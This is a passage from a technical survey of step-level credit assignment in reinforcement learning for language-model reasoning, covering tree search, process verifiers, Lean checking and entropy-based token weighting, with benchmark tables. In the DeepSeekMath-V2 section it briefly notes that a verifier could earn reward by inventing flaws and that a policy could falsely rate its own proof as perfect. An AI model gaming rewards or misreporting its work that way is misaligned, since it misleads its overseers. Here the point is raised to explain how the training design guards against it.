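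Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH rose from 58.8% to 90.0%, and the system solved 8 of 15 AIME problems on average. But the system also searches at test time, guided by the second model, so these figures reflect both the policy's training and the search. Other training methods soon reached similar scores. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 95.9% on 500 MATH problems for R1-Zero, a far larger model trained without search.

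### Sibling steps as preference pairs

Imitation uses only the paths that worked. The tree also contains steps that led nowhere, often right next to better ones, and a pair of such siblings shows the policy which of two continuations to prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of this kind without a separate reward model. For a better step $a^+$ and a worse step $a^-$ after the same prefix $s$, the loss is

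$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss holds the policy to that copy. The loss falls as the better step gains probability relative to the worse one. It contains only the tokens of the two steps. Pairs of separate whole solutions, like GRPO, also penalize the good steps in a failed solution.

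Xie and colleagues take one pair from each depth of the tree, the siblings with the highest and lowest $Q$. Since the values are noisy, they soften each preference according to the visit counts. In the example above, the substitution step gets eight visits and the multiplying-out step gets three, so the loss gives a weight of 8/11 to the stated preference and 3/11 to its reverse. Apart from this weighting, the pairs don't record how much better one step is than the other, so a step that is slightly better than its sibling and one that saves the whole solution each count as one preference.

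They trained Mistral-7B on mathematics and, separately, on multiple-choice questions about science (ARC-C) and common sense (CSQA). The comparison with pairs of whole solutions used a similar amount of compute:

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-C | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 75.9% | 28.9% | 60.6% | 54.1% |
| Pairs of whole solutions | 79.7% | 32.9% | 75.3% | 63.1% |
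| Pairs of steps, all from the initial policy | 79.9% | 31.9% | 70.8% | 68.5% |
| Pairs of steps, from the latest policy | 80.7% | 32.2% | 76.4% | 74.8% |

Step pairs helped a great deal on CSQA, but a model trained to answer those questions without reasoning did even better, at 79.3%. In mathematics, where finer credit should matter most, step pairs were one point ahead on GSM8K and slightly behind on MATH. Giving the search access to reference solutions raised the MATH result to 34.7% and the accuracy of the training signals from 81.2% to 97.9%. This suggests that the quality of the judgments limited the method more than the size of the units.

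Besides checking final answers, the search prompted the policy to judge whether a partial solution was correct and used the probability of a "yes" as a score. On MATH, when the prompt included a reference answer, a correct solution outscored an incorrect one 76.6% of the time. Without the reference answer, the figure was 48.1%, no better than chance, so a model's self-evaluation may be uninformative where it most needs guidance.

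Even an unbiased evaluator produces misleading pairs, because choosing the highest and lowest of several noisy estimates selects for noise. If eight sibling steps all have a true value of 0.5 and each is finished four times, the best will appear to have a value of 0.84 on average, and the worst 0.16. Further search tends to correct the high estimate, since a high score attracts more visits, but a step that fails on its first tries may hardly be visited again. Softening by visit counts doesn't solve this, because it gives the most confidence to pairs in which the lower-scoring step has had few visits.

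The table also shows what happens when the data no longer match the policy. Xie and colleagues prove that such training can fail because pairs from an old policy contain no examples of mistakes that only the new policy makes. Suppose the old policy writes a certain wrong response with a probability of at most 0.001, while the policy in training now writes it with a probability of 0.9. The response has at least an 80% chance of never appearing in 100 pairs. If it never appears, a policy can satisfy every preference and still give the right response a probability of at most 0.1. With enough pairs from the latest policy, this cannot happen in their simplified setting, because each wrong response eventually appears and loses a comparison.

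The theorem proves that the failure can occur, but not that it is common. Fresh pairs added 5.6 points on ARC-C but only 0.3 on MATH, where the initial policy had already trained on similar problems. Keeping the pairs close to the current policy also requires a new search after every update, which repeats the most compute-intensive part of the method.

### DeepSearch

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSearch*, made search part of reinforcement learning. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already had 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning and was improving very slowly. To save compute, they searched only on problems that the policy failed to solve in any of four attempts.

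In DeepSearch, each node of the tree is a passage of 256 tokens. The policy writes eight candidates at every expansion, and the tree can be 64 nodes deep, enough for a solution of 16,384 tokens. In each round, the method compares all unexpanded nodes across the tree and continues from the most promising one, judged mainly by its parent's score, instead of walking down from the prompt. DeepSearch needs no value model, because all its scores come from graded endings.

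A correct ending has a reward of +1. If a round produces no correct ending, the method gives −1 to the wrong path on which the policy was most confident, meaning the one with the lowest average entropy. The idea is that a confident error is more likely than an uncertain one to reflect a habit worth correcting rather than an accident. Each node on the path receives a share of the reward proportional to its distance along the path, with a minimum of 10%. The first time a node lies on a correct path, the method erases its earlier penalties and exempts it from later ones.

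For the four-step example, suppose the search first backs up the failed solution and then finds a correct one of the same length that shares its first two steps. DeepSearch squeezes the scores of unfinished nodes into the range from −1 to 1 and subtracts the average reward of all endings, here zero, to get the advantage:

| Step | True advantage | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0 | +0.24 |
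| 2. Finds a helpful substitution | +0.25 | +0.46 |
| 3. Loses a minus sign | −0.50 | −0.64 |
| 4. Calculates on and states a wrong answer | −0.25 | −1 |

The signs are right wherever a step had an effect, which is clearly better than giving the whole failed solution −1. But a step near the end gets more credit or blame than one near the beginning, whatever it contributes, so step 4 again looks worse than the mistake that caused it. A node that succeeded once in many attempts also keeps its positive score, so the score doesn't estimate the chance of success.

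Wu and colleagues compared the result with simply continuing ordinary training from the same starting point. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Further steps | GPU hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 61.70% |
| Ordinary training | 325 | 326 | 61.78% |
| Ordinary training | 785 | 789 | 62.08% |
| Ordinary training | 1,875 | 1,883 | 62.02% |
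| DeepSearch | 50 | 330 | 62.95% |

The DeepSearch paper emphasizes that its method used 5.7 times less compute than the longest run of ordinary training. But that run did no better than one less than half as long, so the comparison at equal compute is more informative. DeepSearch was ahead by 1.17 points in that comparison. The gain is small, but it came when ordinary training had almost stopped helping.

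Finer credit produced less than half of the gain. The first version, with a plain search and a simpler backup rule, lowered accuracy to 60.27%. After Wu and colleagues changed the rule, accuracy was 61.38% when all nodes of a solution shared the same score and 61.85% when each node had its own. Changes to the normalization raised it to 62.32%, and comparing nodes across the whole tree raised it to the final 62.95%. The choice of failed path mattered about as much, since picking a random wrong path instead of the most confident one gave 62.09%.

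DeepSearch also trains on off-policy data. When a search solves a problem that the policy still can't, the method stores the solution and mixes it with fresh attempts in later rounds instead of searching again. By the fifth round it had stored solutions for 2,894 problems, a third of the problems still in training. These solutions come from earlier versions of the policy. Even a newly found path is off-policy, because the search chose each part of it from several candidates, whereas the policy gradient assumes that text is sampled from the policy without this selection.

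### Learning to turn back

A path taken from a finished search tree leaves out the attempts that the search abandoned. Real reasoning has false starts, and a model trained only on clean solutions gets no practice in recognizing a dead end or deciding where to resume. Writing out the whole search is a poor substitute. When *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* turned an MCTS run into one continuous trace, the trace was repetitive and kept backtracking, sometimes from prefixes with a perfect value of 1.0. The paper attributes this to the exploration bonus, which sends the search back to less-visited branches even when it is already on a correct path.

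*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) keeps failed branches and uses them as training examples. Its method, Pyligent, trains a model to continue, finish, or go back to a numbered earlier step. An exact checker for the task examines every branch. When a branch fails, the training example includes the failed text, and the model must name the last step from which a solution was still possible and give the reason for the failure. In the four-step example, the model should respond after step 4 by returning to the end of step 2. This is another form of credit assignment, since the return point identifies the step that caused the failure. At test time, the program deletes the abandoned steps and leaves a brief note about them so that the model doesn't repeat the error.

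The clearest test was a maze-like graph in which the model sees only the exits from its current position. After training on correct paths alone, Qwen3-0.6B reached the goal in 3.8% of cases; with Pyligent it did so in 76.5%. Of the times it turned back, 47.7% took it to precisely the right place. The task favors the method, because nobody can plan a path through a graph they can't see. The gains were smaller on puzzles that are visible from the start. Qwen3-4B went from 65% to 82% on small Sudokus of mixed difficulty and from 29.4% to 50.4% on Blocksworld, a set of planning problems about stacking blocks. (The abstract gives a gain of only 13 points for Blocksworld.)

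Training more on failures did not always help. On Sudoku, training on the failed branches three times instead of once made the model better at choosing where to return, but the model usually solved fewer puzzles. Choosing a better place to return helps little if the next attempt is no better. All of these tasks also have exact checkers for partial solutions, which ordinary mathematical prose lacks.

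### DeepSeek's trial and the case of formal proof

DeepSeek tried MCTS while developing R1. It prompted the model to mark separate reasoning steps, searched for answers guided by a pre-trained value model, and trained both the policy and the value model on the results. DeepSeek planned to repeat this cycle, as AlphaZero does, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes three obstacles.

The number of possible continuations is far larger than in chess. A tree like DeepSearch's, with eight candidates at each of 64 levels, has about 6 × 10⁵⁷ possible paths, and those eight are a tiny sample of what the policy could write. DeepSeek therefore capped how far each node could expand, but then the search tended to get stuck in local optima, solutions that look better than their neighbors but are worse than others the search doesn't reach. The other obstacle was the value model, which guides every step of the search,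 so its mistakes determine which text the policy learns from. AlphaGo's progress had depended on a value model accurate enough to keep improving from round to round, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one.

As with PRMs, the paper gives no measurements and doesn't rule out that others may succeed. It also reports that search can help a finished model if there is a good value model. DeepSearch avoids the last obstacle by grading finished solutions and reduces the second by comparing nodes across the tree. But it has shown a gain of only about one point on one small model, not the sustained self-improvement DeepSeek sought.

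Search has done much better in formal proof. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that combines a language model with AlphaZero-style search and learning, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People first translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days to solve some of them.

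The difference comes from how much the search can rely on its feedback, not from the size of the search space, since a formal proof also allows an unlimited number of next steps. Lean rejects an invalid step at once, so the search spends no effort building on it. A finished proof is also correct throughout, whereas a right numerical answer can follow from bad reasoning. After each step, Lean lists exactly what remains to be proved, so the value model can evaluate something close to a board position instead of thousands of words that may contain an unnoticed mistake. AlphaProof still uses learned value estimates, and an inaccurate one can send the search in an unhelpful direction, but it can't put a false proof into the training data.

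## Verifiers that check each step

Most reasoning is not written in a formal language like Lean, but other programs and language models acting as judges can check parts of it. Values, branches and search scores estimate how likely the policy is to succeed, whereas a verifier usually checks whether the step is correct.

### Correct steps and useful steps

A step can be correct without raising the chance of success. Restating the problem, as in step 1 of the running example, introduces no error and has an advantage of 0. A correct step can even make success impossible. Suppose a Lean proof must prove "P or Q", and only Q is true. The command "left" replaces the goal with P alone. Lean accepts the command because P implies "P or Q", but the proof cannot be completed from there.

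Conversely, a wrong step may do no harm, and may even raise the chance of success. For example, a model might try 12 as the answer, calculate that it is too small, and use that result to find the right answer.

Correctness also needs a definition. Step 4 of the example follows from the line before it, but its conclusion is false. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, count a step as an error if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding text. They consider the correctness of single steps ill-defined after the first error, so they instead label prefixes, which are wrong if they contain an error. By this rule, the example's prefixes are wrong from step 3 onward.

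Many judges are trained on one property but instructed to assess the other. *StepWiser* prompts its judge to look for explicit errors, but takes the training labels from 16 completions sampled after each step. One labeling rule is Math-Shepherd's hard label, which passes a step if at least one completion succeeds. With 16 completions, it would pass step 3 about 99% of the time. A second rule divides the success rate after the step by the rate before it and passes the step if the ratio exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8. With exact success rates, the ratios for the four steps are 1, 1.5, 0.33 and 0, so this rule passes the first two steps and rejects the last two.

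The second rule also brought the judge closer to human judgments of correctness. ProcessBench contains about 3,500 solutions in which people marked the first error, if there was one. A judge's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy at recognizing correct solutions and its accuracy at finding the exact first error in flawed ones. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored 60.5 after training on ratios and 53.8 after training on hard labels. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge scored about the same with either (36.2 and 36.1). Even with exact ratios, the judge would still reject a valid step toward a hopeless method and accept an error that the policy reliably repairs.

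### Lean proofs inside a structured trace

Lean reports which command in a proof failed, so it can locate errors without a learned judge. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it on logic problems originally written in ordinary language. Each problem consists of facts, rules and a claim, and the model must decide whether the claim is true, false or unknown.

The policy writes its trace in three marked parts, followed by a final answer. The first part argues for the claim and includes a Lean proof of it, the second argues against the claim and includes a Lean proof of its negation, and the third considers whether the facts are enough to decide either way. Each part gets a local reward based on whether its conclusion fits the known label and is consistent with the final answer. For the first two parts, the reward also depends on whether Lean accepts the proof.

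These verdicts enter the update as an addition to the usual advantage. A token in part $r$ of response $i$ receives

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{global}} + \lambda A_{i,r}^{\text{local}}$$

The global term comes from the final answer and the format, as in GRPO. The local term compares a part's reward with the same part's rewards in the other responses. Credit therefore differs between parts, but all tokens within a part get the same credit.

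To test whether the placement of credit matters, Chen and colleagues kept the rewards the same and sent the local advantages to different places. The accuracies are averages over six benchmarks with 1,700 problems, using Qwen3-8B:

| Where the local advantage goes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (GRPO) | 92.70% |
| The part that earned it | 93.67% |
| The whole response | 90.76% |
| A random stretch of the same length | 86.86% |
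| The opposite part (for and against swapped) | 72.75% |

Misplaced credit hurt the model much more than well-placed credit helped it. Swapping is an extreme test because it rewards an argument for the success of its opposite. The comparison with the whole response is more informative. The same local rewards made the model worse than GRPO when they applied to every token, and slightly better than GRPO when they applied only to their own part.

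The improvement over GRPO is 0.97 points, or about 16 problems. Another control suggests that these benchmarks are not very sensitive to the learning signal. Training with random rewards raised accuracy from 90.00% to 91.94%, almost three quarters of GRPO's gain with real rewards.

### Language models as judges

Most solutions are ordinary prose, which Lean can't check. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, have a general-purpose language model read each solution and list its wrong steps. The judge has 70 or 72 billion parameters and gets no training for the task. Each token then receives the reward

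$$R_t = 2r - e_t$$

where $r$ is the outcome reward, and $e_t$ is 1 for tokens in a wrong step and 0 elsewhere. In a solution with the right answer, tokens get +2 in sound steps and +1 in wrong ones. With a wrong answer they get 0 and −1. CAPO turns these rewards into advantages by subtracting the mean over all tokens in the group and dividing by the standard deviation.

The weights ensure that every token in a successful solution gets a higher reward than any token in a failed one. A wrong guess that the model corrects before reaching the right answer gets +1, so training favors it less than the steps around it. When Xie and colleagues made the penalty for wrong steps too large, the model wrote longer solutions with more correct steps but reached fewer right answers. Rewarding steps only for being correct encourages steps that are true but don't help solve the problem. On a 1.5-billion-parameter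 model, average accuracy was 29.4% with a penalty of 1, 28.8% with 0.1 and 27.4% with 5.

The judge reads every solution four times, and its lists of flagged steps are combined by vote. Suppose each reading catches a real error 70% of the time, wrongly flags a correct step 10% of the time, and errs independently of the others. Requiring all four readings to agree almost eliminates false alarms but catches only 24% of real errors. Requiring two of the four, which CAPO calls a majority vote, catches 92% and wrongly flags 5% of correct steps. In the experiments, requiring all four worked better for the two smaller policies, and the majority vote worked better for the two larger ones.

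With the better voting method for each policy model, CAPO's average accuracy in mathematics was 1.7 to 3.6 percentage points higher than GRPO's. The largest gain was on Qwen2.5-7B, where CAPO scored 34.8% and GRPO scored 31.2%, no better than supervised training (31.3%). GRPO with a language model judging only the final result scored 31.1%, so adding a judge does not by itself explain the gain.

StepWiser uses GRPO to train a judge that writes an analysis before each verdict, with a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the label. With the best labeling rule, the judge scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 39.7 for a classifier trained on the same labels. Both the analysis and the reinforcement learning contributed to this gain. With the ratio labels, a judge that gave its verdict without an analysis scored 47.9, compared with 60.5 for one that wrote an analysis first.

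These verdicts can be used to select solutions for fine-tuning or to guide the policy while it writes, but they do not enter a policy gradient. To guide the policy, the program deletes any step the judge rejects and the policy tries again, up to five times. This raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 MATH problems from 73.3% to 79.0%.

### Verifying whole proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2

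Proofs in ordinary prose have no final answer to check against an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and score it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs for training, and the verifier's reward depended on how close its score came to theirs.

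A verifier could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented the problems it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier to check whether the listed problems exist and justify the score, and multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second one's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores remained as accurate as before. But the second verifier produced the ratings used for both training and this measurement, so some of the increase may reflect its biases.

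The policy writes a proof and then reviews it. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of the review, which depends on how accurately the policy scored its own proof and on the second verifier's rating. For a proof that scores 0.5, the policy can earn 0.62 with an honest review but at most 0.50 if it claims the proof is perfect.

GRPO then assigns this single reward to the whole response. The verifier may identify a gap in a particular line, but the update doesn't treat that line differently from the rest. The details still help the policy, which learns to find and repair problems before finishing and can revise a proof in response to a review. With up to 16 rounds of revision and 64 reviews of each new proof, the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate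 competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs. The results are strong evidence that a model can judge written mathematics well enough to train another, but they don't test credit for individual steps.

### Credit up to the first error

If a verifier can find the first error, the simplest rule is to reward the steps before it and penalize the rest. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this rule called Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO). VPPO uses a PRM with 7 billion parameters only to locate the first error, which it takes to be the first step with a score below 0.8.

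VPPO applies the rule to solutions with wrong answers. It gives tokens in the good prefix a reward of 0.5 and later tokens 0, and it gives every token of a correct solution 1. It then subtracts a baseline, computed by averaging the rewards within each solution and then averaging those means across the group. It does not divide by the standard deviation.

Take eight solutions of equal length, four of them correct and four like the running example, with step 3 as the first error and steps of equal length. Each failed solution averages 0.25, so the group mean is (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.25) / 8 = 0.625. The table also gives CAPO's advantages, assuming that its judge lists steps 3 and 4 as wrong. The last column applies VPPO to a group in which all eight solutions are like the example:

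| Step | True advantage | GRPO | CAPO | VPPO | VPPO, all eight wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0 | −1 | −0.58 | −0.13 | +0.25 |
| 2. Finds a helpful substitution | +0.25 | −1 | −0.58 | −0.13 | +0.25 |
| 3. Loses a minus sign | −0.50 | −1 | −1.35 | −0.63 | −0.25 |
| 4. Calculates on and states a wrong answer | −0.25 | −1 | −1.35 | −0.63 | −0.25 |

When half the group succeeds, both methods still penalize the helpful substitution, though less than the error. For instruction-tuned models, Liu and colleagues recommend raising negative advantages in the good prefix to zero. When every solution fails, GRPO provides no training signal, but VPPO reinforces the first two steps and discourages the last two. Neither method distinguishes the substitution from the restatement, because both steps are correct. They also penalize step 4 as much as step 3.

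The rule makes use of failed solutions, which GRPO treats as uniformly bad. Of 3,000 failed solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and the good prefix made up 34% of the steps on average. Liu and colleagues also found eight AIME problems that the model failed in all 32 attempts but could solve from at least one of its own good prefixes. However, they sampled 32 continuations from every good prefix, or up to 1,024 further attempts per problem, so some of those successes might have come from the extra sampling alone.

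The training results include two useful comparisons. One baseline mixes the average PRM score into a single reward for the solution. Another gives failed solutions a single reward based on the share of steps before the first error. Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, the accuracies were:

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
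| Average step score, one reward | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Share of steps before the error, one reward | 32.4% | 35.0% | 43.1% |
| VPPO | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

Information about the first error helped most when it was used to decide which tokens got credit. VPPO doesn't credit the very end of the correct prefix, because doing so led the policy to split its work into many small steps.

The rule fits poorly with traces in which the model corrects itself. If a model makes an error, repairs it and then fails because of a second mistake, VPPO penalizes everything after the first error, including the repair.

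### Checking intermediate answers

A program can check a step without judging its reasoning if the step ends in an answer that is already known. In *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) create such answers for hard problems with a method called Subproblem Curriculum Reinforcement Learning (SCRL). A language model turns a reference solution into a series of questions, each with a checkable answer, that build up to the original problem. The policy receives all the questions at once and answers them in order, in marked sections.

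Only an unbroken run of right answers earns credit. If the policy gets the first, second and fourth of four questions right, SCRL changes the rewards from (1, 1, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 0, 0). It then applies GRPO's formula to each question separately and gives the result to the tokens of that answer. Suppose four attempts have corrected rewards of (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0). The advantages are:

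| Attempt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Original problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | +0.58 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | +0.58 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | −1.73 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

With only the final reward, all of these advantages would be zero. This matters for hard problems, because if each ordinary solution has a 1% chance of success, a group of eight contains no right answer 92% of the time. Each subproblem also lies on a route that is known to work, so solving it correctly is a useful step toward the final answer. But with the correction, a model can get no credit for reaching the final answer by another route after missing an earlier question.

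The list of questions also reveals part of how to solve the problem, and the model won't have that list in a test. SCRL therefore samples half of each group from the original problem alone and trains on those solutions with ordinary GRPO. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, SCRL's average accuracy was 4.1 points higher than GRPO's on Qwen3-4B-Base and 1.9 points higher on Qwen3-14B-Base. These gains combine the effects of finer credit and easier questions.

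Sometimes a trace already contains intermediate answers, as when a model writes "the answer is 12" and then keeps checking. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) compare each such answer with the correct one and divide the trace at these points. Their method, DASH, credits a later segment if it ends in the right answer, including when it corrects an earlier wrong one, and penalizes it if it ends in a wrong answer. If a model finds the right answer and then abandons it, the text before the first answer gets a small positive signal, and the text that led away from the right answer gets a penalty.

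With a 4-billion-parameter model, DASH raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 56.95% to 57.48% when added to GRPO, and from 58.13% to 59.45% when added to Dr. GRPO, a variant with different normalization. Lee and colleagues expect DASH to help most where models often abandon right answers. But on the 2025 AIME problems, where this happened most often, adding DASH to Dr. GRPO lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 47.5%. The most important component in the trial with GRPO was partial reward for a whole trace that had contained the right answer; without it, average accuracy fell to 54.6%, below the starting model's 55.65%.

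### Step scores learned from final answers alone

A verifier can also learn to locate errors without step labels or extra completions. Jia and colleagues start from the idea that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, so a solution is wrong if any prefix contains an error. Their model predicts a probability of error $p_t$ for each prefix and combines the predictions into one for the whole solution:

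$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Training compares $\hat p$ with the correctness of the final answer. Prefixes that look more suspicious get more weight, and a smaller α increases the differences in weight. For predictions of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, $\hat p$ is 0.61 at α = 1 and 0.85 at α = 0.2. Using only the highest prediction would match the principle exactly, but when Jia and colleagues tried this, the model gave every prefix before the complete solution the same uninformative score. Spreading the weight makes the model learn from earlier prefixes too. The assumption fails when flawed reasoning reaches the right answer, because training then treats every prefix as correct. Jia and colleagues tested the scores for finding errors and choosing among finished solutions, but not for reinforcement learning.

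### Errors, cost and translation

Small verifiers still miss many errors, especially in harder mathematics. These ProcessBench scores come from StepWiser and from Jia and colleagues' 2026 comparison. GSM8K is the easiest of the benchmark's four problem sets, and Omni-MATH consists of olympiad-level problems:

| Verifier | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no special training | 36.5 | 27.4 | 32.6 |
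| Weakest link, 3B | 48.4 | 29.4 | 37.6 |
| Weakest link, 7B | 65.7 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
| StepWiser, 7B | 72.4 | 52.4 | 61.9 |
| StepWiser, 7B, vote of eight | 72.9 | 54.0 | 64.1 |

A score of 61.9 could mean that a judge recognizes 75% of correct solutions and finds the first error in 53% of flawed ones. Larger judges may do much better, but the figures show why the same verifier can be useful on easy problems and unreliable on hard ones.

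Long traces give a verifier more chances to make mistakes. If it wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, it will raise a false alarm in 18% of correct solutions with ten steps and in 95% of those with 150. Under a first-error rule, a false alarm early in a failed trace also causes all the sound steps after it to be blamed. The StepWiser paper reports that traces from open reasoning models often have more than 150 steps when divided at line breaks, each only about 30 tokens long. Its experiments excluded these models because they would have taken too much compute. The experiments instead used models trained to divide their shorter solutions into complete thoughts, which reduced the average number of steps from 9.9 to 6.8 for the larger model.

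Repeated checks reduce some errors. If each of the 64 reviews in DeepSeekMath-V2 had an independent 5% chance of detecting a subtle flaw, all of them would miss it less than 4% of the time. But repeated checks don't help with a flaw that the verifier never detects.

The compute and labeling needed depend heavily on the type of verifier. VPPO's PRM scores steps without generating text, and a training step takes about 1.1 times as long as with GRPO. CAPO's judge is about ten times the size of its largest policy and writes four critiques of every solution. For StepWiser, labeling the training data with the 7-billion-parameter model took 14 days on eight A100 GPUs, and training the judge took another five. Shao and colleagues automated their labeling by running many reviews of each proof and having the second verifier confirm the reported problems. This replaced human labels completely in the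 last two rounds.

Formal checkers avoid errors of judgment but require translation into a formal language. In VeriLogic, Lean accepted 58.0% of the formal problem statements at first and 99.6% after the model had revised them using Lean's error messages. The share of successful proofs rose from 42.3% to 76.4%. Lean checks that a statement is well formed, but not that it means the same as the original. If the translation drops a condition, Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. The data set also contains only problems whose translations passed Lean's checks, and for true and false claims the proof had to pass as well. The results are therefore weak evidence about problems that are hard to formalize. Translation also raised accuracy more than training did, from 80.70% to 90.00% before any reinforcement learning.

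Outside mathematics, logic and programming, it is often unclear what a verifier should check. DASH needs intermediate answers that a program can recognize and compare with a known result, and SCRL needs a reference solution with checkable parts. DeepSeekMath-V2 avoids the need for an answer key by scoring proofs against written criteria, but mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a gap in a proof. Experts reading a legal argument or a business plan may disagree about which step is wrong, and a judge trained on their labels would reflect that disagreement.

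## Weighting tokens by the model's own statistics

The cheapest way to vary credit within a solution needs no verifier, critic or extra rollouts. It keeps GRPO's advantage $A_i$ for solution $i$ and multiplies it at each token by a weight:

$$A_{i,t} = w_{i,t}\,A_i$$

The weights come from numbers the model already computes, such as its next-token probabilities, or from extra computation on the finished solution. Most methods rescale the weights to average 1 over a solution, which moves credit between tokens without changing the total.

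### Training on the most uncertain tokens

Several tree methods branch where the policy is uncertain about its next token, and the same measure can serve as a weight. Token entropy is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $v$ that the policy could write at position $t$. With natural logarithms, a nearly certain choice and an open one give:

| Next-token probabilities | Entropy |
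|---|---|
| "7" 0.99, "8" 0.01 | 0.06 |
| "So" 0.5, "But" 0.3, "Wait" 0.2 | 1.03 |

Entropy measures the policy's uncertainty at a position, regardless of which token it then samples. Weights based on the sampled token's improbability behave differently, because the policy can sample an improbable token even where it was almost certain of another. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026), which weights tokens by entropy, warns that improbability-based weights conflate rare picks with uncertain decisions and can destabilize training.

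Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. Just over half had entropy below 0.01, and a fifth had entropy above 0.672. Words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose" tended to have high entropy, while word endings and parts of formulas had low entropy.

They then trained on the most uncertain fifth of the tokens in each batch and ignored the rest. Their baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty for drifting from a reference model. The accuracies are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

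| Base model | All tokens | Most uncertain fifth | Gain in points | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.71% | 54.23% | 0.5 | 4,022 → 5,508 tokens |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.40% | 64.39% | 3.0 | 4,752 → 7,628 tokens |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.59% | 70.69% | 4.1 | 5,849 → 7,227 tokens |

The gain grew with model size. On the 2025 AIME problems, it was 0.8 points for the smallest model, 4.8 for the middle one and 11.0 for the largest. The smallest model did much worse when trained only on the other 80% of tokens than when trained on all of them. Keeping 10% or 50% of tokens instead of 20% made little difference for the smallest model, but the two larger models did slightly worse with 10%.

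As in SPO, leaving out the nearly certain tokens loses little because their advantages are tiny, but that does not explain why it adds four points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the mask keeps the policy's entropy high, so the policy explores more, and that small models lack the capacity to benefit. But the trend is based on three models, all of which also wrote longer answers.

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later reported less favorable results for the same mask on two other models. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mask averaged 47.9%, compared with 47.2% for DAPO and 43.8% for GRPO. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it averaged 53.7%, below both DAPO (55.1%) and GRPO (53.9%).

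Because the mask ranks tokens across the whole batch, it also moves credit between solutions as well as within them, as *CreditFilter* (2026) points out. Suppose a batch contains a confident right solution of 1,000 tokens and an uncertain wrong one of 5,000. The mask keeps the most uncertain fifth, or 1,200 tokens, of which perhaps 50 come from the right solution and 1,150 from the wrong one. The wrong solution now has 23 times as many tokens as the right one, up from five times as many before the mask. *CreditFilter* ranks tokens within each solution instead.

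### Who gets the blame in a failed solution

He and colleagues prove that the mutual information between the next token and the reward, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, cannot exceed the entropy $H_t$. A nearly certain token therefore deserves little credit, though an uncertain token may also deserve none. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write either of two tokens, so the entropy is 0.69. If one token leads to success 75% of the time and the other 25%, the mutual information is 0.13. For the earlier choice between "So" and "Thus", it is 0.

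The limit also does little to distinguish between very uncertain tokens. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most log 2, or about 0.69 nats, of information, so a token with an entropy of 3 can receive no more credit than one with an entropy of 0.7. In the measurements by Wang and colleagues, the most uncertain fifth of tokens starts at an entropy of 0.672, so the limit is nearly the same for all of them.

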